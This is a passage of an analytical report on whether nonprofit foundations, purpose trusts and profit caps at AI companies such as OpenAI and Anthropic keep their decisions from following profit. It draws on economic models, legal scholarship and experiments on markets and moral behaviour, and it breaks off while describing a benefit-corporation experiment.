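# Whether nonprofit control can keep an AI company's incentives from tracking profit

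## The claim and the company structures it concerns

Some of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have legal structures that are rare among technology firms. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to those who control it. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company chooses much of the board. The claim behind these structures is that when people or bodies with aims other than money hold power over an AI company, its decisions will follow profit less closely than an ordinary company's would.

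The usual argument for the claim starts from harm to outsiders. Anthropic appealed to externalities when it announced its trust in 2023. Externalities are harms or benefits to people who never agreed to the transaction that causes them. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly and can demand prices or terms that reflect how the deal affects them. The general public has no contract with an AI developer, so it can't demand compensation for a risk to national security or a sudden disruption of the economy. An ordinary company's board also has little reason to act on the public's behalf. Directors who spend money on protecting the public answer for it only to stockholders, who elect them and can remove or sue them. The company also often pays directors in its own shares.

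How far to take this is disputed. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes turning the core AI labs into not-for-profit bodies under collective ownership, with their research "decoupled from the profit motive". The legal scholar Gad Weiss is sceptical. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), he argues that mission-minded outsiders often lack the leverage or expertise to hold their own against founders and investors, even when they have formal control.

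### Who holds control and who receives the profits

A share in an ordinary company combines two kinds of rights. Control rights are the power to choose directors or decide what the company does. Cash-flow rights are a claim to part of its profits or of its value in a sale. Companies have long known how to separate the two. Whitehead points out in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that the founders of Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta keep voting control while owning a minority of the equity. Those founders still grow richer when the share price rises. The structures this report examines aim to give some control to a mission guardian, a person or body with power to override investors for the sake of the company's stated mission.

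Control can also mean more than electing a board. OpenAI's foundation has approval rights over safety and security decisions and can halt the release of a model, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the company's earlier restructuring plans.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. A purpose trust is set up to serve a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. A capped-profit structure limits how much investors can earn and sends anything above the limit to a nonprofit.

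| Structure | Control rights | Cash-flow rights | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Stockholders, who elect the directors | Stockholders, without limit | Meta |
| Public benefit corporation | Stockholders, though directors must also weigh a public benefit | Stockholders, without limit | xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, until May 2024 |
| Nonprofit parent | The nonprofit, which appoints the company's directors | All stockholders in proportion, the nonprofit among them | OpenAI since October 2025 |
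| Purpose trust with board seats | Trustees for some or most directors, stockholders for the rest | Stockholders; the trust receives nothing | Anthropic |
| Capped profit | Depends on the design; at OpenAI, the nonprofit parent | Investors and staff up to the cap, the nonprofit above it | OpenAI from 2019 to 2025 |

Companies combine these forms. Anthropic is a PBC with a trust, and OpenAI's operating company is now a PBC under a nonprofit parent. PBC status alone changes only the directors' duties, not who holds votes or receives profits. A trust like Anthropic's changes who holds votes but leaves profits alone. A cap limits profits, but its effect depends on how high it is set. Weiss recounts that OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their original stake, so someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion before the cap had any effect.

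All of these can serve as a mission lock, which is any legal device that makes it hard for a company's owners to change or ignore its purpose. Some are easy to remove. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, reports that xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023 and dropped the status thirteen months later by amending its charter, without announcing the change.

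Nonprofit control of a business is fairly common outside AI. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, list Carlsberg, Rolex, Hershey and the *Guardian* newspaper among the examples. A nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in a business is called an enterprise foundation, or industrial foundation. These foundations control businesses for different purposes. The Carlsberg Foundation spends its dividends on scientific research, which makes the brewery an income-generating for-profit, a business that a nonprofit controls in order to fund its charitable work. The Scott Trust, which owns the *Guardian*, exists to keep the newspaper's editorial interests free of commercial pressure. This makes the newspaper a socially oriented for-profit, a business that a nonprofit controls so that the business itself serves the mission. The difference matters for the claim because a foundation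 that owns a brewery to fund research has every reason to want the brewery to make money, so its control gives little ground for expecting the brewery to behave differently from other breweries.

OpenAI's foundation is arguably in both positions. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation and the company share one mission, which points to a socially oriented business. The foundation also received 26 per cent of the company's stock, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. It plans to fund work on disease and on protection against AI's risks, and it can give away more whenever the share price rises. Its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to tax filing figures in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes *The New York Times*.

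### The stakeholders who are supposed to care about something else

The claim relies on people and bodies that are meant to act for reasons other than their own financial gain, but their positions differ widely. A controlling foundation may have both votes and a large sum of money at stake. Anthropic's trustees have votes but no money at stake, because they act through a single share that carries no economic rights and that they cannot sell, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

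A charity can also own stock in a company without having any control over the company. Donor-advised funds are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, such funds hold about 4.6 million Anthropic shares that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes under irrevocable proxies.

Founders and staff who have promised to give their wealth away are the hardest case to classify. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of theirs, and under the plan for the company's stock-market listing they jointly direct one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A founder who will keep only a fifth of the proceeds has less to lose personally when the company turns down a lucrative deal. But a founder who intends to spend the rest on good causes also has a reason to want more to give, so it is unclear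 whether the pledge changes how much money the founder wants the company to make.

### Level and response

Whether such a company earns less than it could is easy to confuse with whether its choices change when more profit is at stake. Much of the economic debate on corporate responsibility concerns the first question. For example, Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor (2008), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens*, ask how to think about firms "sacrificing profits in the social interest". Profit tracking, as used here, concerns the second question. A company tracks profit if its choices shift with expected profit much as those of an ordinary profit-seeking company would.

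A simple model shows how a company can give up some profit while its incentives still track profit. Suppose a developer can delay a new AI model by three months for extra safety tests, and the delay would reduce its expected profit by *c*, after accounting for any lawsuits or bad publicity the tests would prevent. An ordinary company delays only if *c* is zero or less, meaning the tests pay for themselves. A company with a mission puts some value *B* on the added safety, beyond any financial benefit, and delays whenever *c* is smaller than *B*.

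Let *B* be $100 million. If the delay costs $60 million, only the company with the mission waits, and anyone who examined its accounts would find a real sacrifice. If a rival is about to launch and the cost of waiting rises to $400 million, both companies release on schedule. The mission has raised the cost at which the company gives way from zero to $100 million, and above that the two companies behave alike.

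The company stops responding to profit only if *B* exceeds any cost it is likely to face, or if it follows a rule that forbids the release whatever the cost. A commitment strong enough to govern a small research lab may be too weak for a company that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars, because more money is at stake. Low profit is poor evidence that a company has stopped responding to profit, since waste or bad luck can also reduce earnings.

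### Four channels from profit to decisions

Profit can influence what a company does through the goals of whoever controls it, the pay and shares of its managers and staff, its need for capital, and competition. Investors who elect a board generally want a return, while a foundation or trust that controls a company may want something else.

But whoever sits on the board, the people who run the company and build its products have their own interests. Weiss explains that startups typically pay founders low salaries and give them large equity stakes so that they will work to raise the company's value. Startups also use the hope of large gains on shares to compete for employees. In June 2026, OpenAI was planning to let employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. An engineer who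 expects to sell shares in such a sale has a reason to dislike any decision that might lower the price.

Developers of large models need enormous sums of money and vast amounts of computing power, and whoever supplies these can attach conditions, even if they have no votes. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would have turned the money into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional form, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. Weiss argues that even guardians whose interests match society's perfectly might yield to investors if the company would otherwise fail. A mission can also make it more expensive to raise money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that PBC status could lead some investors to discount Anthropic's stock, in which case the company would have to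 sell a larger stake to raise the same amount.

Competition pushes companies toward profit even when their owners are sincere about the mission. Reinhardt and Stavins (2010), in *Corporate Social Responsibility, Business Strategy, and the Environment*, ask whether a firm can keep sacrificing profit or whether a competitive market will make such efforts "transient at best". For AI, *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the strong prediction that only profit-maximisers will stay at the frontier, because investors and suppliers of computing power have to justify what they spend. Anthropic makes a milder version of the point in its account of its own strategy. It says that its safety research depends on building frontier models, that commercial success helps to pay for them, and that it can influence its rivals only if it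 remains a viable competitor. A controller who cared only about the mission could therefore pursue profit quite hard as a means to it.

Changing who governs a company directly affects only the controller's goals. A foundation or trust can affect the other channels by using its power, for instance by cutting stock-based pay, refusing an investor's terms or letting a competitor stay ahead. Each of these choices has drawbacks that the foundation or trust must be willing and able to accept. A profit cap is a partial exception because it limits what staff and investors stand to gain, but a cap at 100 times the original investment leaves most of the ordinary incentive intact.

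### Which decisions count as evidence

Most of what a company does cannot show whether its structure matters. Anthropic says that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions, and it does not expect its trust to intervene in them. Safety testing, for example, may reassure business customers, and a cautious reputation may help with regulators and recruits. If Anthropic is right, it would build a long record of responsible conduct whether or not the trust had any effect.

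Research on other companies gives reason to take this possibility seriously. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, describes companies that adopted ethical practices selectively, when these suited their business incentives. In 2010, the economists Bénabou and Tirole distinguished three meanings of corporate social responsibility: taking a longer view, doing good on behalf of stakeholders who want it done, and philanthropy initiated by insiders. A company that takes a longer view may just be better at seeking profit, but to outsiders its conduct can look the same as generosity by its managers.

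So a decision is evidence about the claim only where mission and profit favored different choices. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made a similar point about Anthropic in the report carried by Boston 25 News, saying that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". Declarations do not meet this standard. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, but a warning that directors may do this is not evidence that they will.

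Applying the test requires knowing which option the mission favoured and which option the decision-makers expected to be more profitable, including any long-run effects on reputation. A single costly choice in the mission's favour shows that the company gave up profit on that occasion. To learn how the company responds when different amounts of money are at stake, we need several such choices, or one commitment that the company kept or abandoned as its cost grew. To attribute the choices to the company's structure, we also need some reason to think that an ordinary company in the same position would have chosen differently.

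## What economic and legal theory predicts

Economists and lawyers studied how nonprofit status affects a business long before any AI company had it. They disagree about whether barring the people in charge from taking the profit changes how a business acts when more money is at stake.

Hwang and Lund call Henry Hansmann's 1980 theory the leading economic account of why nonprofit businesses exist. Hansmann, a legal scholar, began with contract failure, the problem that buyers often cannot check whether a seller has done what it promised. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of a donation for famine relief abroad. The donor never sees the food arrive, so a for-profit relief company could deliver less and keep the difference. A nonprofit's managers cannot pay the difference to themselves, so they have less to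 gain by cheating and donors have more reason to trust them.

### Why a selfish founder might choose nonprofit status

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned this idea into a model that works even if the founder is entirely selfish. The founder first decides whether the firm will be for-profit or nonprofit. The firm then sells one unit of a product and collects the price before making it. Last, the founder picks the quality *q*, at a cost c(q) that rises faster and faster as quality improves. No court can verify quality, so no contract can guarantee it. Buyers know this and pay according to the quality they expect:

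P = z − m(Q − e)

Here *z* is the price of a product of full quality *Q*, *e* is the quality buyers expect, and *m* is how much they care about each missing unit of quality.

Cutting quality saves money, but each unit cut also leaves the founder worse off by *b*, which may reflect a damaged reputation or real concern for customers. A for-profit founder keeps every dollar saved, and so improves quality only until the cost of the next unit, c′(q), equals *b*. A nonprofit founder can benefit from a surplus only through perks, such as a better office or longer holidays. A dollar of perks is worth *d* to the founder, which is less than a dollar of cash. The nonprofit founder therefore gains less from each dollar saved and cuts quality less, improving it until d × c′(q) = b.

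A hypothetical example shows why a selfish founder might choose nonprofit status. Suppose full quality is 4, quality *q* costs q²/2 to produce, *b* is 2, and a dollar of perks is worth 50 cents to the founder. The for-profit founder then delivers quality 2, and the nonprofit founder delivers 4. Suppose also that buyers pay 16 for full quality and 4 less for each missing unit. The for-profit firm sells at 8 and spends 2, leaving 6. Its founder also loses *b* for each of the two missing units, or 4 in all, and ends up with 2. The nonprofit sells at 16 and spends 8, leaving a surplus of 8 that is worth 4 to its founder as perks, so a selfish founder prefers the nonprofit.

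If the price of full quality rises to 40, the choice reverses, because the founder ends up with 26 from a for-profit and 16 from a nonprofit. Glaeser and Shleifer show more generally that higher profits make nonprofit status less attractive, and conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. They add that the commitment has value only if the founder cannot later convert the firm and pocket the gains.

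Under the same equations, if each unit of quality cost ten times as much, the for-profit founder would deliver quality of 0.2 and the nonprofit founder 0.4. The nonprofit would still deliver twice the quality of the for-profit, but quality would fall by nine-tenths at both firms.

The model also differs from the AI case in who can reward the founder. Glaeser and Shleifer's founder accepts weaker incentives because buyers pay a higher price in return, but the outsiders whom an AI company might harm pay it nothing. Weaker incentives would still protect them if someone inside the company felt the cost *b* on their behalf. But a selfish founder would have no reason to choose those incentives unless the company needed donors or employees who cared about outsiders. Glaeser and Shleifer allow for donors and employees, and find that founders who care more about quality usually have more to gain from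 nonprofit status.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and that it is a mistake to compare a nonprofit manager's gain from cheating with a for-profit manager's. The comparison can mislead because a manager who gains little by cheating may also lose little by it. In the example above, if *b* were only 1 at the nonprofit, its quality would drop to 2, the same as at the for-profit firm.

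### Shareholders who care about more than money

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, leave shareholders in charge but question whether they want only money. For a shareholder who worries about pollution, preventing it is often cheaper than letting the company pollute and spending the extra profit on cleanup. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that leaving coal unburned is more efficient than removing its pollution from the air afterwards. Hart and Zingales argue that when prevention is cheaper, managers should follow their investors' preferences and not just the share price. They suggest shareholder votes on company policy as one way to learn those preferences.

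Hart and Zingales's theory also explains how a company can abandon its owners' good intentions, which they call amoral drift. Suppose a woman owns 100 shares worth $100 each, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $105 a share. She would gain $500 by selling, and she would pay $50,000 to prevent the pollution. But if her shares have a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell prevents, on average, only five cents' worth of harm by her own valuation. She sells, and other shareholders reason the same way. A board that expects this pollutes first, to keep the share price too high for a bidder. A direct vote on pollution avoids the problem, because her ballot affects her profit and the harm only if it is decisive. The tiny probability reduces the expected gain and the expected harm in the same proportion, so she can vote for the outcome she prefers.

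According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, the remedies that Hart and Zingales consider include charter provisions, shares with unequal votes, and an entrenched board like that of a charitable foundation. The best theoretical argument for a mission guardian is probably that when five people decide whether to release a dangerous model, none of them can treat their own vote as irrelevant. But this doesn't show that the five will care about safety. Feeling responsible for the decision leads them to act on the preferences they already have, which may be mostly about money.

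### Monitoring without residual owners

Taking power from shareholders also weakens the people with the clearest reason to watch the managers. As residual owners, shareholders receive whatever is left after the business has paid everyone else, so waste costs them money. Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026) cites two 1983 papers by the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen for the standard model of this problem. Under that model, a company controlled by a nonprofit looks badly designed, because nobody at the top gets richer by stopping waste.

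Nonprofits also face a weaker threat of takeover. The Cato Institute's *Control Without Ownership* reports that hospital systems bought 4.8 per cent of for-profit hospitals each year, and that the rate was 2 percentage points lower for similar nonprofits. Poor finances made a nonprofit hospital more likely to change hands, but poor service or a lack of charity care did not.

Managers whom nobody monitors can neglect both profit and the mission and do what suits them, so weak monitoring may not make a company follow profit more closely. *Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector* (Malani, Philipson and David, 2003) describes a 1973 model by Mark Pauly and Michael Redisch in which doctors take over a nonprofit hospital because there is no investor to compete with them for control. They then run it to maximise income per doctor instead of profit for investors.

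Philipson and Lakdawalla (2001), in *Medical Care Output and Productivity in the Nonprofit Sector*, reply that donors can monitor nonprofits. They treat donors as investors who want a return in kind, such as more patients treated, and will stop giving to an organisation that wastes money. They also point out that founders choose nonprofit status, which would be odd if it simply made their organisations inefficient. The reply is weaker where donations are small, and Philipson and Lakdawalla acknowledge that donations supply little of the capital in many health care industries. It is weaker still for AI companies that now raise their capital from investors.

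### A mission that works like a higher price

Philipson and Lakdawalla show that even if monitoring works perfectly and the controllers care about something other than profit, a firm may still respond to prices much as a profit-maximiser would. An ordinary firm expands until the cost of one more unit equals its market price, *p*. A firm that also values its output for its own sake, at *v* dollars a unit, expands until that cost equals *p* + *v*. It acts like an ordinary firm that receives a higher price or, equivalently, has lower costs.

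If the cost of the next unit equals the number of units already made, an ordinary firm facing a price of 10 makes 10 units. A firm whose mission adds a value of 4 to each unit makes 14. When the price rises to 15, the ordinary firm makes 15 and the firm with the mission makes 19. The mission adds four units at either price but doesn't change the response to the price increase, which is five units at both firms.

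How a nonprofit-controlled AI company behaves depends on what its controllers value. Controllers who believe that wide use of AI benefits humanity would release more models than an ordinary company, and perhaps sooner. Controllers who value safety research for its own sake would hire more safety researchers, as if each cost less than their salary, but would still employ fewer when salaries rose. Philipson and Posner argue in *Antitrust in the Nonprofit Sector* that altruistic firms gain from exploiting market power just as other firms do.

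In some versions of the theory, nonprofits respond to price even more strongly than for-profit firms do. Malani and colleagues model a nonprofit that cares about how much it produces and must end up with zero profit. It spends any surplus on producing more, so its output rises more steeply with price.

All of this assumes that the controllers trade the mission against money at a steady rate. The model does not fit an absolute rule or a mission whose value rises with the profit.

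### A worked example

An invented company makes it possible to compare these cases. It chooses a level of safety effort, *s*, to make the following sum as large as possible:

(1 − w) × k(100 − s²) + w × bs

The company's profit is k(100 − s²), where *s* is the level of safety and *k* sets the scale of profit. Each extra unit of safety reduces profit by more than the one before and is worth *b* to the mission. The weight *w* measures how much the controllers care about the mission compared with profit, from 0 for an ordinary company to 1 for one that ignores profit. It describes the controllers' motives, not the company's legal status. *Nonprofit Production and Competition*, an earlier paper on the economics of nonprofits, explicitly distinguishes the two.

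A little more safety costs the company 2(1 − w)ks in weighted profit and gains wb for the mission. The company stops where the two are equal:

s = wb / (2(1 − w)k)

| Situation | *w* | *b* | *k* | Best *s* | Profit given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 out of 100 |
| Company with a mission | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 16 out of 100 |
| The same company when profit is ten times larger | 0.5 | 8 | 10 | 0.4 | 1.6 out of 1,000 |
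| Profit and the value of safety both ten times larger | 0.5 | 80 | 10 | 4 | 160 out of 1,000 |
| Investors insist on a profit of at least 90*k* | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | About 3.2 | 10 out of 100 |

When the scale of profit rises from 1 to 10, safety effort falls by nine-tenths, even though the controllers care about the mission as much as before. The company is ten times richer but gives up less money for safety. To keep *s* at 4, the controllers would have to raise the weight they put on the mission from 0.5 to about 0.91.

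Safety effort stays at 4 if *b* grows in step with *k*. This could happen in AI, because a more capable model may be both more profitable and more dangerous. If so, a company with a constant mission would spend more on safety as it grew. But profit can also rise for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a rival's mistake or a new group of customers. Then *k* rises without *b*, and safety effort falls. Controllers may also be slow to revise their estimate of the danger if they learn of new profits much sooner than new risks.

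If investors demand a profit of at least 90*k*, *s*² can't exceed 10, so the level of safety, *s*, can't exceed about 3.2. This limit is the same at any scale, but it has no effect on a company that would choose less safety anyway. When *k* is 10 and *b* is still 8, for example, the company chooses an *s* of 0.4, which already meets the investors' demand. A lack of conflict between investors and a mission guardian could therefore mean either that the guardian has resisted pressure or that it no longer asks for anything expensive.

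### Selection by competition

Competition can force firms to earn a minimum profit even if no investor asks for one. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms that make money survive and the rest fail, whatever their managers were trying to do. An industry can therefore end up full of firms that look as if they maximise profit, even if none of them set out to. Andrei Shleifer applied similar reasoning to ethics in 2004. When a practice such as child labour lowers costs, firms that use it can undercut firms that refuse, and competition spreads the practice.

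In theory, competition can also favour the firm with a mission. Lakdawalla and Philipson (2006), in *The nonprofit sector and industry performance*, conclude that nonprofit firms have a competitive advantage over for-profit ones. Their earlier paper explains that a firm that values its output will stay in business at a price that gives an ordinary firm no profit. If there are enough such firms, they push the price so low that the profit-seekers leave.

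But someone has to cover the losses, and Philipson and Lakdawalla assume that firms with these preferences are scarce. An AI company that must raise billions from investors who expect a return cannot accept losses forever. Its mission also differs from the model's, because the firm in the model wants to produce more, while a company that delays a product for safety leaves more of the market to its rivals. A better reply to Alchian is that selection is slow, especially among companies with large profits. The hypothetical company that chooses *s* = 4 still earns 84 out of a possible 100, which is enough to survive unless rivals use their extra 16 to overtake it.

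### A charity that lives on its shares

In Eldar and Ørberg's legal theory, a nonprofit that controls an income-generating for-profit wants cash from it. A foundation that makes grants every year needs income every year, including in a recession, when donations fall and a diversified portfolio is worth less. A controlling stake in a brewer or a drug company lets the foundation decide when to take a dividend. Eldar and Ørberg compare these foundations to families who live off a family firm, since both want long-run profit as well as regular payments.

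Regulators may push in the same direction. In one Danish case, a company had paid out only 6 per cent of its surplus to the foundation that owned it. The regulator held that the foundation should have used its power as shareholder to get more. A charity may also decide it would do better without the business. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, needed steady money for grants, while its drug company needed to reinvest. The trust struggled to reconcile the two, and in 1995 it sold its remaining shares in the company to a competitor, Glaxo.

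A nonprofit may not need any share of a company's profit to guard its social mission. One nonprofit guards the mission of Cafédirect, a British fair-trade coffee company, through a single "golden share" that lets it veto certain changes. The business may still pursue profit, particularly if it has outside investors. According to Eldar and Ørberg, such investors can get around a nonprofit's formal control by donating to the nonprofit and gaining influence over it, or by supplying money that the business cannot do without.

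Eldar and Ørberg see OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as a shift from the socially oriented model toward the income-generating one, because it lifted the limits on investors' profits and turned the foundation toward spending its own share on charitable goals. The worked example shows why this matters even if everyone at the foundation is selfless. The directors of a foundation that owns the whole invented company might gain nothing personally but count each dollar of profit as a dollar's worth of good, because it pays for grants. They would then maximise *k*(100 − *s*²) + 8*s*, choosing an *s* of 4 when *k* is 1 and 0.4 when *k* is 10, as the half-selfish controllers did. If the foundation owned only 26 per cent, as OpenAI's did after the restructuring, it would choose more safety at every scale, but its choice would still fall from 1.5 to 0.15 as *k* rose from 10 to 100.

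One answer is to give the votes and the money to different bodies. At Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, a trust holds all the votes and a separate nonprofit receives the profits. Anthropic's trust also has no economic stake. A very rich foundation may also have less use for each additional dollar. Glaeser and Shleifer find a similar effect for donations, which make a nonprofit's founder less tempted to cut quality for another dollar of surplus. The effect is weaker if the foundation's wealth is mostly stock in the company it controls, because a fall in the share price makes the foundation poorer and each additional dollar more valuable to it.

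Hwang and Lund are more optimistic about nonprofit control in general. In their theory, a shared purpose motivates employees and substitutes for much of the shareholder control found in other companies. Eldar and Ørberg object that this doesn't distinguish a brewery that funds research from a company with its own social mission. The objection seems right about the brewery, but where the business itself carries out the mission, purpose could still guide employees in decisions that the board doesn't see.

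### Staff and partners with a stake in future profit

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their shareholders' power but argues that they targeted the wrong group. Hart and Zingales had in mind a public company with scattered shareholders. A young AI company depends instead on scarce staff and a technology partner that supplies computing power, and it pays both partly in equity because it is short of cash. The chapter uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who have a large stake in future profit and can cripple the company by leaving.

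Equity can also make employees and suppliers want the company to take more risk. A salaried employee has a reason to prefer a stable employer, and a supplier who is owed money prefers a customer who will be around to pay, but shares give both a large gain if a gamble succeeds. In February 2024, OpenAI employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, nonprofit status works by making a dollar of surplus worth less to the people who decide on quality. Shares in a for-profit subsidiary make that dollar worth its full value to the staff again, even if the parent is a nonprofit. If staff threaten to leave unless profit stays high, they impose the same kind of minimum as the investors in the worked example.

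The chapter's main case is the staff revolt of November 2023, which helped to overturn the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman. The chapter describes its explanation as speculative. Employees who feared for their shares would have revolted, but so would employees who trusted Altman or wanted to keep their team together. The power to leave also doesn't always serve profit. Researchers who joined a company because of its safety mission can threaten to quit over a reckless release, and a company that cannot replace them has to listen. The theory therefore requires employees who have power and whose shares matter more to them than the mission when the two conflict.

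The chapter considers paying staff in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals. But someone has to measure safety, and a board that has drifted from the mission could set easy goals. Such awards also usually run for about three years, while some of the dangers may take decades to appear. The chapter also considers raising cash through unusual forms of debt, including low-cost loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. It says there are probably too few lenders willing to accept a poor return for the sake of the mission. It concludes that if the public thinks AI poses serious threats, it should not leave the solution to private arrangements.

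### Predictions that data could test

These theories often agree that a mission changes the level of safety or quality. They disagree more about what happens when the profit at stake changes, and about which features of a company matter.

| Theory | What should happen as more profit is at stake | A further sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The ban on paying out profit weakens the incentive to cheat | Quality falls, but stays above a for-profit rival's | The advantage appears mainly in quality that buyers cannot check |
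| Controllers feel responsible for harm | Depends on what they value | Direct votes and small boards protect the mission better than scattered shareholders do |
| The mission works like a higher price | The company responds in the same direction as a for-profit rival | Output is higher at any given price |
| Staff capture a company without owners | Staff income rises, perhaps without more output | The company limits the number of people who share in the surplus |
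| Competition selects for profit | Companies can afford a mission if margins are wide | Differences between companies shrink as competition increases |
| A charity needs income from its shares | The charity gives way more often | A guardian with no stake, or with other wealth, holds firmer |
| Superstakeholders restore the pressure | Staff and partners resist costly decisions more strongly | Resistance follows the size of their stakes, whoever elects the board |

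Some of these signs are hard to observe. Glaeser and Shleifer warn that quality too vague to write into a contract may also be too vague for researchers to measure. A study that finds no difference in recorded quality may therefore have missed the difference their theory predicts. Staff behaviour in a crisis is also hard to interpret, unless researchers can compare employees who hold many shares with those who hold few.

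Price changes offer a better chance to tell the theories apart. Malani and colleagues point out that a nonprofit that values quantity should expand more than a for-profit firm when the price of its product rises, whereas a nonprofit controlled by its doctors might shrink. They found very few studies of outcomes on which the theories disagree. A good test of the claim about AI companies needs *k* to change while *b* stays fixed, so that more money is at stake for the same safety benefit. An experimenter can arrange that directly, and a change in what insurers pay hospitals can come close. Such a change is much harder to find at an AI company, because the model that would earn the most is often also the one that poses the greatest risk.

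## Experiments on unselfish motives in markets and delegated decisions

In a laboratory, researchers can raise the money at stake while keeping the harm the same. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020), Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir gave students in Zurich a choice between cash and a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In the simplest version, 102 students each saw 21 ways to split 20 francs with a passive partner. For each split, they chose either the money or the donation, knowing that the experimenters would carry out one of their choices at random.

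Of these students, 41 per cent would give up the donation for 10 francs or less, and another 21 per cent needed between 11 and 20. They behaved like a company that gives up safety once it costs more than a fixed amount. The remaining 38 per cent refused every sum. They may have had a rule against taking the money, or a price above 20 francs.

Ignorance of the moral issue is unlikely to explain the result. In a separate group of 62 students, 61 expected most people to call taking the money socially unacceptable.

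### Competition and moral behaviour

The Zurich experiment was a response to *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), a well-known study in which people in Bonn chose between receiving €10 and saving a surplus laboratory mouse that would otherwise die. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46 per cent took the money. In a market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. In this version, 72 per cent of the 36 sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values.

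Breyer and Weimann (2015), in *Of morals, markets and mice*, warned against drawing policy conclusions from such an ambiguous result. They pointed out that the "buyer" and "seller" had identical roles, so it's unclear whether the bargaining was a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir also noticed that people who decided alone in Bonn chose once, while those in the market played ten rounds. The Zurich experiment therefore tested both versions with one round and with ten.

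With one round, 41 per cent of those who decided alone and 42 per cent of those in the market would take 10 francs or less. With ten rounds, the figures were 69 and 75 per cent, and the gap between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance. Repetition, rather than the market, had lowered moral standards.

Part of the effect of repetition arises because Falk and Szech measured morals by each person's lowest price over all ten rounds. About 60 per cent of the students who decided alone for ten rounds changed their price at least once. Going by each student's median price instead, 57 per cent would take 10 francs or less, both in the market and outside it. But the lowest price may be the right measure for an AI company, because a board that approves several releases a year has to reject every dangerous model if a single one could do lasting harm.

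A much larger project also found little sign that competition makes people behave worse. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited independent teams to design tests and ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 online participants. On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 of a standard deviation, a small effect. The half of the designs that other researchers rated more highly gave no clear evidence of harm. The true effect varied a lot between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.169. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten.

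So if competition pushes AI companies toward profit, it probably does so mainly by changing what they can afford and who keeps their jobs. Any direct effect on people's morals seems weak.

Restraint can even be profitable when customers care about harm to others. In a 2015 experiment, Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao set up markets in which sellers could offer a cheap product that harmed a third party or a more expensive one that did less harm. In Switzerland, many buyers and sellers kept choosing the less harmful product, and buyers paid extra for it, even when more sellers competed. The harmful product was more common in China. In both countries, people showed less concern for the third party as consumers than when making a similar choice outside a market.

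FORRT's database entry for this experiment, *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, lists one replication, from 2019, which succeeded. The replication also found that people were only slightly less willing to prevent harm when it was spread over many victims. That is encouraging for AI, where the possible victims include the general public. But buyers' restraint in the original experiment depended on price, and they seemed to treat harmlessness as another product feature. A company that relied on such customers would still have a reason to cut back on safety as it became more expensive.

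### Managers who answer to owners

*Cui Bono, Benefit Corporation?* (Fischer, Goerg and Hamann, 2014) came closest to testing the claim. In the experiment, 293 people, nearly all of them students or graduates, played company owners and managers. In each of ten rounds, someone divided 10,000 units of play money, worth €12.50, between the owner and a charity. The researchers then paid out one randomly chosen round in real money.

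Some owners made the decision themselves. Others had to leave it to a fixed-wage manager they could not replace. A third group chose one of three competing managers each round, and only the one they hired was paid. The managers could not keep any of the money they divided. Some managers read an excerpt from Germany's corporate governance code, which tells managers to run the company in the interest of stakeholders, including the general public.

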